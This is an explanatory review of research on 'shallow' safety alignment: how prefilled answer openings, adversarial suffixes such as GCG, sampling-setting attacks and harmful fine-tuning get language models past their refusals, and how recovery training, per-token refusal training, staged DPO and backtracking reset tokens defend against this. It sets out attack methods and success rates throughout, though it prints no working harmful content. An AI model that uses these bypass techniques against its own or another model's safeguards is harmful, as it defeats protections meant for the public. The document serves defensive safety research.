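# Training language models to stay safe beyond the first tokens of a response

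## What does it mean for safety training to go deeper than the opening tokens?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. These models usually decline by opening with a stock phrase like "I cannot" or "I apologize". In 2024, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind reported that, in the models they examined, safety training had changed little about the responses beyond that opening. When they supplied the first words of a compliant answer, the model often went on to comply. They called this shallow safety alignment. Researchers have since tried several ways to make models turn away from a harmful answer even after it has begun.

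### How a model writes and how it learns to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and the answer so far. The software running the model then picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the answer. The computation is the same whether the model or someone else wrote the earlier tokens. Text that someone else places at the start of the answer is called a prefill.

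A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably refuse unsafe requests. Developers then align it, usually with a mixture of methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in example answers, some of which are refusals. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request. Its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, measured against the starting model. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* points out that because losses like this specify only the gap, the probability of a rejected, unsafe answer can rise while the gap widens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring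 answers more likely.

### Shallow and deep alignment

Take a harmful request x and a harmful answer h, whose first token is h₁. The probability that the model writes h is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

If training drives P(h₁ | x) to zero, the whole product goes to zero, and the model looks safe in any test where it writes its own answer from the start. Yet P(rest of h | x, h₁) may still equal 1, and in that case anyone who can supply h₁ will get the rest of the harmful response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses this extreme case to explain how harmful behaviour can remain beyond the first token.

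An invented example shows how much even a small chance of refusing later in a response would matter. If a model can never turn to a refusal after the first token, a prefilled harmful answer always runs to its end. If the model instead has a 5% chance of turning to a refusal at every token, the share of answers still harmful after n tokens is 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% after 5 tokens, 36% after 20 and about 0.6% after 100. If the same 5% chance applied only to the first five tokens, 77% of the answers would run to the end. No real model has a constant chance of refusing at each token. A short harmful answer may also be complete within 20 tokens, so it matters how soon the refusal comes, not only whether it comes.

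Qi and colleagues similarly call alignment shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to induce a basic refusal. They call it deep if the model can recover from a harmful beginning, so that the probability of continuing a harmful response h after its first k tokens stays low for every k, or at least up to a fairly large k. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) define shallow alignment more formally: at early positions the aligned model matches its safety training data, and past some later position its next-token probabilities are almost those of the base model.

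Depth here means position in the answer. People sometimes also use the word for whether refusals survive further training, but a model could have either kind of depth without the other.

### The 2024 diagnosis

Qi and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

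The researchers then tested how much of the safety came from those phrases alone. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had received safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training can therefore achieve nearly all of its visible effect by making a refusal phrase likely at the start of a response.

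To test whether aligned models rely on this shortcut, the team collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests, fed the same text to the aligned model and the base model, and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It was much higher over the first few tokens than deep in the answer, where the aligned model's predictions were similar to the base model's.

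Behaviour followed the same pattern. With nothing prefilled, the aligned Llama model almost never gave a harmful answer. With five harmful tokens prefilled, it did so in 42.1% of cases, with ten in 51.5%, and with forty in 57.0%. Most of the rise comes from the first five tokens. The rate levels off well below 100%, so the later positions had some protection, though the scoring method, discussed below, may not have counted some partly harmful answers.

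These models are old and small, and the diagnosis rests on less evidence than its frequent citation suggests. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same concentration in early positions in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as the known condition of current models, but it cites the 2024 paper for this and does not newly survey leading commercial systems. Another measurement suggests that alignment can be shallow to different degrees. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the log-probability of each token of an unsafe answer before and after alignment. Between positions 20 and 100, an ordinary alignment run still lowered it by 3.3 on average, compared with 9.0 for a run that presented the training data in a staged order.

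A divergence curve also needs careful reading, because it shows where training changed the model, not how the model will behave. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment of the request before committing to a decision. The divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Judging by the curve alone, the reply might look unprotected, but the paper reports that training hardened the reply too. Prefilling a harmful answer and measuring how the model continues is a more direct test.

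### Why ordinary training stops at the opening

Part of the explanation is that training data rarely contain a refusal after a harmful opening. People who write example answers do not naturally comply for two sentences and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what it would have written next. Safety recovery training addresses this gap with artificial examples in which a refusal follows a harmful beginning.

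Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions are still uncertain or wrong. Once an answer has begun "I apologize, but I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well, so training on those later tokens changes it little. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its probabilities at that position is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw scores. The learning signal from that position therefore disappears as ε approaches zero.

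Their measurements support the argument only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token climbs steeply after the opening positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but only to levels they discuss as around 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the bound no longer restricts anything. They accept that they have shown only a soft analogue of their assumption. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a related result by another route, proving that the alignment gradient concentrates on the positions where harm is decided and vanishes beyond them. If either account is right, more of the usual training will not make safety deeper. Training has to put the model into harmful continuations and provide a signal for leaving them.

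### What the attacker controls

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. Three threat models matter for judging this research, and a defence against one may do little against another.

In the simplest case, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and some companies have offered it to customers of their API, the interface through which outside software uses a model. Qi and colleagues cited Anthropic's Claude as an example in 2024. Prefilling bypasses the refusal phrase, and deep alignment by definition addresses this case. An attacker who controls the sampling settings can get a similar effect less precisely, by drawing many answers at unusual settings, since one may by luck not open with a refusal.

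More often the attacker controls only the prompt. In an adversarial suffix attack, software searches for a string that, when added to the end of the request, makes the model likely to begin with something like "Sure, here is". The best-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), aims for the same compliant opening that a prefill inserts directly, so a model that recovers from bad openings should resist it to some extent. Other prompts disguise the request so that it does not look harmful. Deeper safety training seems less likely to help with those, since a model that does not treat the request as harmful at the first token may not do so at the fiftieth.

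The third attacker can change the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, include both people who hold the weights of an open model and customers who upload a dataset to a company's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning can alter every probability in the product above, including any that deeper training has lowered, and a few training steps can be enough to remove a model's refusals. A company that runs the fine-tuning can choose the loss function as a defense, but nobody can impose one on a person who has downloaded the weights. The same study found that customers can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally, using harmless data.

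### What an attack success rate measures

Nearly all the evidence in this field consists of attack success rates (ASRs). An ASR is the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful answer under a given attack. It depends on the requests, the number of attempts allowed, and who or what judges whether an answer is harmful.

HEx-PHI, the most common source of requests in this line of work, comes from the 2023 fine-tuning study by Qi and colleagues, who sorted the uses prohibited by Meta and OpenAI into 11 categories and wrote or collected 30 requests for each. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) lists the categories, which range from malware and physical harm to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. All categories count equally in the attack success rate (ASR), so an ASR of 9% could mean scattered failures or a model that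 gives financial advice whenever asked and refuses everything else.

The number of attempts can affect the ASR more than the choice of attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of ASR. One is averaged over attempts, one counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds, and one counts it as broken if any of several different attacks succeeds. In another invented case, if each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the same model has an average ASR of 2% and an ASR of 64% over 50 attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue on grounds like these that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. In their view, many published comparisons don't meet both conditions.

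The judge is usually another language model. For HEx-PHI, GPT-4 reads the request, the answer and the policy and gives a score from 1 to 5. Both the 2023 and the 2024 study count only a score of 5 as harmful, although under their rubric a 4 already means that the answer contains explicitly prohibited content but does not directly fulfil what the user wanted. A model trained to recover could therefore provide something prohibited, break off, score 4 and count as a success for the defence. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the same requests with a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, and counts scores of 3 and above as harmful, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with those of the 2024 paper.

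The choice of judge can swamp every other difference. In the 2023 study the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples and scored its outputs with five tools:

| Tool | Share of outputs flagged |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1.5% |
| Detoxify | 3.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 10.3% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 77.0% |
| GPT-4 judge, score 5 | 88.8% |

The three lowest figures come from tools built mainly to detect toxic or explicit language, which polite instructions for fraud do not contain.

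Judges designed for the purpose also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked four of them against human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three small chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Gao then put a one-sentence refusal in front of answers the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text intact. The chat models reversed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, and the classifier in 0.4%. These rates do not carry over directly to recovering models, which refuse after the harmful text, or to GPT-4, which Gao did not test. But they are a reason to doubt a chat model's scores for answers that mix compliance with refusal.

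*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers produced under attack and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after correction for false alarms. However, people labelled only answers that a first judge had already flagged, which excludes the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore applies to contested answers and gives little evidence of how often judges miss harm. The labellers also rated whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work, so even a perfectly judged ASR measures the model's willingness to comply more than the danger of its answers.

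## Can a model be trained to refuse after it has begun to comply?

Models can be trained to refuse after they have begun to comply, at least when they are small open-weight models and the prefill is no longer than a few dozen tokens. Qi and colleagues published a simple method for this alongside their 2024 diagnosis, and it needed only 256 harmful requests. Later researchers have tried to make the switch to refusal more reliable, and some of their methods get part of the benefit without training on late refusals.

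### Training on a refusal that comes late

Each safety recovery example is built from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Qi and colleagues cut h off after k tokens and append r. In their printed example, the user asks for bomb-making instructions, and the answer gets a few words into the first step before switching to "I cannot fulfill your request". The result is not coherent English, which is partly why human writers and ordinary reinforcement learning do not produce such examples. Qi and colleagues see a link to exploration, the problem of getting a reinforcement learning system to try things it would not otherwise do, but they do not pursue it.

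Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

L = −α · E[log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] − (1 − α) · E[log P(y′ | x′)]

The first part raises the probability of the refusal, given the request and the cut-off harmful answer. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so this part does not train the model to write them. The second part uses harmless requests x′ from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, paired with answers y′ that the original model wrote. Training on those answers keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original while the first part changes how it responds to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2, which gives the harmless examples four times the weight of the harmful ones.

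The harmful prefix in each example is k tokens long. Half the time, k is zero and the example is an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. In one pass through the 256 triplets, about 128 would have a harmful prefix, and only about six would have a prefix of one to five tokens. A model that resists five-token prefills after this training has probably learned something general about breaking off a harmful answer, since so few of its training examples had prefixes that short.

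Lyu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that odd examples like these would help. They argue that more training steps do not strengthen the weak learning signal at late positions, because if the first update leaves those positions close to the base model, the signal is just as weak for the second update and those that follow. They propose breaking the consistency of harmful text at late positions, which makes the gradient there larger. One way is to splice a refusal into the middle of a harmful sentence, because the model gives a refusal very little probability at that point.

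### What changed in Llama-2

Meta had not published its alignment pipeline, so Qi and colleagues could not retrain the model from scratch with recovery examples included. They fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat instead. Afterwards its predictions on harmful answers differed from the base model's far beyond the opening tokens, and attacks succeeded less often:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
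|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

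The prefill results are strong, but all four lengths fall within the range used in training, so they do not show what happens with longer prefills.

The gain is smaller against GCG. Although this attack relies on a compliant opening, it still worked about half as often on HEx-PHI as it did before the training. This may be because a GCG suffix stays in the prompt and can influence every later token, including those where the model would otherwise start to refuse, while a prefill leaves the prompt unchanged. Varying the sampling settings, another attack, succeeded 11.3% of the time against the same trained model on one set of requests and 1.0% on the other, so a single figure for this attack would depend heavily on the requests.

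The experiment tested one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. It showed that a small amount of artificial data can train a model to refuse after it has begun to comply. Most later methods build on this result or are compared with it.

### One turn per answer, or one at every token

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, studied the same problem by measuring where in a response refusals occur. They sent 800 queries to two of Meta's safety-trained models under six kinds of attack and found that the models almost never began to refuse after the first five tokens. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced a refusal word within the first five tokens of 478 answers and later in only 2. For LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, the counts were 441 and 2.

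The researchers' second argument for late refusals does not depend on prefilling. At the first token, a model has only the request to judge by, and the harm may not be clear from the request alone. In CodeAttack, the prompt asks the model to complete a program, and the harmful question appears only as the model writes the code. By then, a model that can refuse only at the start of its response can no longer do so. Deeper training seemed least likely to help against disguised prompts like these, so CodeAttack is a useful test of that expectation.

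Their method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), uses the same triplets and adds a second term:

L = −log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₁…hₜ₋₁)

The first term is the recovery objective, except that k can be as large as the full length of the harmful answer. The second term raises the probability that the next token is "sorry" at every position t in the harmful answer. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore trains the model to switch to a refusal at 200 positions, while a single recovery example does so at only one. Neither term trains the model to write the harmful tokens. In the earlier invented example, the model had a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at each token. DeRTa in effect tries to raise that chance at every position.

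Yuan and colleagues trained base models on 60,000 helpful examples and 3,000 harmful requests. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the refusals, and a LLaMA3-8B-Instruct that they had deliberately fine-tuned to comply wrote the harmful answers. They scored the attacks by hand. For LLaMA3-70B they also tested each term alone:

| Training on LLaMA3-70B | CodeAttack | PAIR | JailbreakChat | SelfCipher | CompletingAttack | AutoDAN |
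|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 76.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% | 95.0% | 74.0% |
| Harmful prefixes only | 88.0% | 78.0% | 35.5% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 28.0% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| Both | 21.5% | 24.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

The closest of these attacks to a plain prefill is CompletingAttack, which strips out the formatting that marks the user's and the model's turns, so that the model continues the text. Training with harmful prefixes alone cut its success rate to 25.0%, from a starting rate that the paper gives as 95.0% in its table and 90.5% in its running text. The researchers' own run of Qi and colleagues' method also scored 25.0% on this attack. But prefixes alone did not reduce the success of CodeAttack or of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Nearly all of the improvement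 on those two came from the term that works at every position.

To test whether exposure to harmful answers was enough, the researchers ran DPO on the same safe and harmful answers. ASRs fell for most attacks but not for CodeAttack, which suggests that the explicit turn to refusal is what helps. But the second term is summed over every token of a harmful answer, so it also gives refusal much more total weight in the loss, and the ablation does not separate the effect of that weight from the effect of the number of turns. Some of the effect could come from the model becoming more inclined to apologise in general. DeRTa did increase over-refusal until the researchers added borderline examples to the training data.

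DeRTa also shifted refusals later in the answer. Depending on the variant, 50% to 55% of refusal words came after the start of the answer, compared with only 20% after ordinary safety training. With training at every position, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal word past the 30th token.

A model that refuses late might give away something harmful before it apologises. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues rescored the answers under a stricter rule that counts any harmful step or piece of information as a failure. The results barely changed, because in almost all cases the model refused before the first harmful step. An answer such as "Sure, here are the steps: Sorry" still passes under this rule because it contains no harmful step or information.

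The same training also helped a model that already had safety training. On LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, the average ASR over the six attacks fell from 34.9% to 2.2%, and the ASR for CodeAttack fell from 80.5% to 5.5%. So being able to refuse partway through a response makes a large difference for at least one kind of disguised prompt. It helps there because the harm becomes clearer as the response continues, which will not be true of every disguise.

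### Preference data with and without a late correction

Preference training can also teach a model to recover. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Xu, Cai and colleagues that proposed synthetic preferences for "course-correction". *SAFER* (2025) describes one way to construct such data. The model first writes an assessment of the request and then its answer. In a basic pair, a correct assessment followed by a safe answer is preferred to an incorrect assessment followed by an unsafe one. For requests that the model may misjudge at first, the example begins with part of an incorrect assessment, continues with the correct one and ends with the safe answer. The model corrects itself in the assessment, before it starts to answer, so this trains it to revise a judgement more than to stop partway through a harmful answer.

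*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* tests whether preference training can keep a model safe beyond the first tokens without any corrections in the data. It uses ordinary pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, which were hard to find. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular public dataset, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had only marked the safer of two answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had preferred the more helpful one. Filtering left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. Data like these may partly explain the weakness of ordinary preference training.

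The method keeps the DPO loss but changes the order of the training data. For each request, the untrained model writes an answer. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, then measures how similar this answer is to the safe and unsafe answers in the training pair. The difference between the two similarities determines the pair's difficulty, and a pair is easy if the model's answer already resembles the safe one. Training has three stages of increasing difficulty, and each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After each stage, the current model replaces the reference model against which DPO measures change.

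The researchers measured depth with what they call per-token suppression. For an unsafe answer y, it is

δ(t) = log P_before(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log P_after(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Across 200 unsafe answers and three models, the averages for positions 20 to 100 were 3.3 for ordinary DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. With natural logarithms, this means ordinary DPO made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, while staged training made it about 8,100 times less likely.

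For the prefill test, the researchers took the first 20 tokens of harmful answers from the dataset released with the dual-objective work. All three models were versions without their original safety training, so whatever resistance they showed came from the new training:

| Model | No safety training | Ordinary DPO | Staged DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
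| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

These gains are real but small next to the change in suppression, probably because δ(t) follows one fixed wording. A model can give very low probability to each word of a particular harmful answer and still write another harmful answer in different words. The answers used for the measurement also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, where suppression should be strongest.

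On Qwen3-8B, sorting the pairs from easy to hard made almost no difference by itself, leaving the prefill ASR at 59.3%. Gradually adding harder pairs lowered it to 44.6%, updating the reference model between stages lowered it to 43.0%, and doing both lowered it to 23.5%. DPO keeps a model near its reference, so each reference update lets the model move further from where it began, which may explain some of the added depth. The benefit grew with model size at first. Averaged over the attacks, staged training was about 5 percentage points ahead of ordinary DPO for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 26 to 27 points ahead for the 4-billion and 8-billion models, though these runs used a single random seed.

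### Strengthening a refusal that is already there

Recovery examples train a model to stop complying and refuse, but a model may still recognize an answer as harmful while continuing it. *J-Anchor* (2026) reports that as prefilled tokens accumulate, refusal weakens faster than the model's internal recognition of harm. It uses this finding in a defense that requires no training. The defense anchors to the model's internal state from before the attack and selectively restores refusal as the model processes the prefill and generates the rest of the response. If recognition does outlast refusal, training mainly has to make recognizing harm lead to refusal again.

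Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also began without training. They ran the base model and the aligned model side by side and looked for tokens to which the base model gave more probability. Before each token was chosen, they lowered the scores of these tokens in proportion to the gap:

new score = aligned score − α · (base score − aligned score)

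This equals (1 + α) times the aligned score minus α times the base score, so it exaggerates the difference safety training made. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut the attack success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%. The small change that safety training made at later positions was evidently in a useful direction but too weak.

Running two models for every answer takes a lot of computation, so the researchers instead trained a single student model to match a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. This is the same exaggeration with α at 0.2. On harmful answers, an extra penalty pushes towards zero the scores of the 100 tokens that the base model ranks highest. The training data included both the 330 harmful HEx-PHI requests with answers and mathematics problems, which helped preserve general ability.

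For the main test, they took 384 requests from AdvBench and prefilled the compliant opening that AdvBench supplies for each. Human raters judged the answers, and only the top score of 5 counted as harmful:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

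The 2024 diagnosis was based on Llama-2 and the first Gemma. Under a prefill that only promises to comply (middle column), these later open-weight models did far worse than Llama-2, so the problem did not fade with newer releases, at least at this size. The training helped Qwen-2.5 much less than it helped the other models.

After training, Qwen-3-8B's harmful answers fell from 369 to 63 out of 384. Before training, the model explicitly discussed safety in 145 answers, but 136 of these were still harmful, often because the discussion came after the harmful content. After training, it explicitly discussed safety in 231 answers, and 196 of these were safe. Bach and colleagues interpret this as a move from belated to preventive reasoning. However, another 125 safe answers contained no such discussion, so explicit reasoning cannot account for the whole improvement.

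The same work also reports an ASR of 44.5%, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% for three other methods, but these figures come from a separate experiment from the Qwen-3 test. The researchers first damaged an aligned model's safety by fine-tuning it on Dolly, a harmless set of instructions, and then compared ways of preserving or restoring that safety. The three other methods, Vaccine, SaLoRA and Safe LoRA, are designed to limit damage from fine-tuning, not to help a model recover from a prefill. The undamaged model had an ASR of 47.4%, so the repair returned the model to roughly its original level of safety, with little sign of added depth.

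It is also unclear whether the more elaborate method beats plain recovery examples. The researchers compared the two on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where prefill ASR was 0.8% after Qi and colleagues' training on recovery examples and 0.5% after the more elaborate method, a difference of about one answer out of 384. Under GCG, the rates were 1.6% and 0.4%, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 0.9 points over five runs. Testing both methods on the harder cases, Llama-3.1 and the two Qwen models, would be more informative, but the comparison covers only Llama-2.

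Their account of the mechanism also has a gap. Bach and colleagues treat tokens that the base model favours as a sign of incomplete safety learning. But any two models that differ will have such tokens, because each model's probabilities add up to one, and most of the ones they found were punctuation and formatting. These tokens became more frequent after their training, which the researchers take as confirmation that the penalty works. An increase cannot easily be evidence of success if the same tokens are a sign of incomplete training. The fall in ASR does not depend on this interpretation.

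Some defences designed for other purposes also help against prefills. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) targets attacks in the prompt, but it also lowered the average ASR from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Three models stayed at or below 5.5%, so the other two must still have averaged at least 46%. The paper concludes that some models may need training aimed at prefills. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains models to adopt a safe role and finds that, for most of the base models tested, prefilling "Sure!" raises ASR less than it does after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A one-word prefill is a mild test because it contains none of the harmful answer.

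### Wider examples and an earlier start

Recovery examples in the 2024 style cut a harmful answer at different points but vary little else, though an attacker can write a prefill in many ways. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses 23 different prefills for each harmful request, based on a published taxonomy of attack strategies and written by a Gemma model with its refusals removed. Consistency training aims to make a model respond to a request the same way whether or not an attacker has added something to it.

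The paper also measures the effect of prefill attacks by subtracting the model's compliance rate without a prefill from its rate with one. A model that complies with 4% of harmful requests normally and 30% under attack scores 26 points. This isolates what the prefill adds, unlike an ordinary ASR. But a model that complies with nearly every harmful request without a prefill would also score well, so the figure should be reported with the normal compliance rate.

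Qi and colleagues added recovery examples to a finished chat model only because they had no access to its original training. Yuan and colleagues showed that these examples can be included in a base model's first round of instruction training, mixed with twenty times as many helpful ones. LLaMA3-70B trained this way had an average attack success rate of 8.8%, compared with 2.2% for Meta's instruction-tuned version after training with the same method. This comparison doesn't show whether it is better to add the examples during or after instruction training, because Meta's version had already been through extensive safety training.

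Developers could start even earlier, during pretraining. Late in an answer, a shallowly aligned model predicts tokens much as its base model does, so a base model that had already learned to break off harmful text might keep some of that tendency after alignment. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) filters harmful text from the pretraining data, rewrites some of it with safer context, tags unsafe passages so that the model can tell them apart from the rest, and adds conversations in which the assistant refuses. These conversations would teach recovery only if the assistant sometimes starts to comply before refusing. If it always refuses at the start, they would repeat the bias towards early refusals that Yuan and colleagues found in ordinary safety data.

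## What is gained when a model can discard what it has written?

A model trained on recovery examples can stop partway through a harmful answer, but what it has already written stays there. With backtracking, the model marks that text for deletion and the user receives only what follows. In tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, backtracking made prefill attacks much less successful. It also kept models safer than ordinary safety training did when researchers drew many answers to the same request. The protection partly depends on software outside the model, which has to delete the text before anyone reads it.

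### A token that cancels the draft

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a reset token when an answer turns unsafe. Like Yuan and colleagues, they expected harm to be easier to detect once an answer has begun. They also pointed out that safety training cannot cover every language, encoding and phrasing a request might use.

Each training example starts from a request x with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻. The researchers cut y⁻ at random points and ran the pieces through Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, until it flagged one as unsafe. That piece, u, became the harmful prefix. If the cut came too early, u would contain no sign of harm. If it came at the end, the model would learn to finish the harmful answer before resetting. The supervised loss is

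L = −E[log P(reset, y⁺ | x, u)] − E[log P(y⁺ | x)]

The first term raises the probability that the model follows u with the reset token and then the safe answer. As with recovery examples, u serves only as context. The second term is ordinary training on safe answers.

The researchers then applied DPO to two kinds of preference pair:

| Purpose | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
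| Reward a needed reset | Unsafe prefix, reset, safe answer | The whole unsafe answer |
| Penalise a needless reset | The whole safe answer | Start of the safe answer, reset, unsafe answer |

The two responses in a pair begin with the same words. DPO depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so the shared opening cancels out, and training acts only on whether the model resets or carries on. But in the pairs that penalise needless resets, the rejected response always ends in an unsafe answer, so a model can learn to avoid that ending without learning that resetting a safe draft is wasteful. Zhang and colleagues mention pairs in which a needless reset leads to another safe answer, but did not try them.

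In one printed example, a user asks for a manifesto urging union workers to commit violence. A Llama model trained on the same data as the backtracking model, but without resets, agrees and writes more than 200 tokens of it. The backtracking model writes "Sure," followed by the reset token, and then asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way. The discarded word stays in the model's context while it writes this reply. Once the reply is complete, the serving system deletes everything up to and including the reset token, so the user sees only the reply.

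### Fewer unsafe answers and many needless resets

Zhang and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using about nine ordinary examples for every safety example. They tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts from four public sets:

| Model and training | Unsafe answers, no resets | Unsafe answers, with resets | Share of answers reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, supervised only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
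| Gemma-2-2B, supervised and DPO | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised and DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

For Llama with DPO, unsafe answers fell from about 54 to about 15. (The paper's abstract gives a starting rate of 6.1%, but its results table gives 5.2%.) Supervised training alone did little because the models almost never reset. After DPO they reset at least half of their answers to these prompts, though far fewer would have been unsafe. In one example the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again at greater length. The models hardly ever reset on harmless requests.

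The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, filtered the training data, chose the unsafe prefixes and judged the final answers, so the models may have learned to match its classifications, including its mistakes. The gain was also uneven. On one set of 100 prompts, Gemma's unsafe answers rose from 5 to 8.

The benefit was larger when the models sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. With one sampled answer per prompt, resets lowered the unsafe rate from 14.4% to 2.8% for Llama and from 25.2% to 7.6% for Gemma. A reset lets the model discard a compliant opening that random sampling happens to produce.

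Zhang and colleagues also drew ten answers per prompt and counted the prompt as a failure if any answer was unsafe. Resets lowered the failure rate from 66% to 16% for Llama, and from more than 80% to 39% for Gemma. If each attempt independently had a 2.8% chance of being unsafe, about 25% of prompts would fail rather than 16%, so Llama's failures seem to cluster on certain prompts. Even with resets, a user who can try ten times would get an unsafe answer from Llama to about one prompt in six.

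### What the resets did under attack

The researchers tested the DPO-trained models against four attacks. They assumed that the attacker knew the weights and the defence but could not write the reset token or change its probability.

| Attack | Gemma, no resets | Gemma, with resets | Llama, no resets | Llama, with resets | Llama answers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
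| GCG suffix | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive suffix | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

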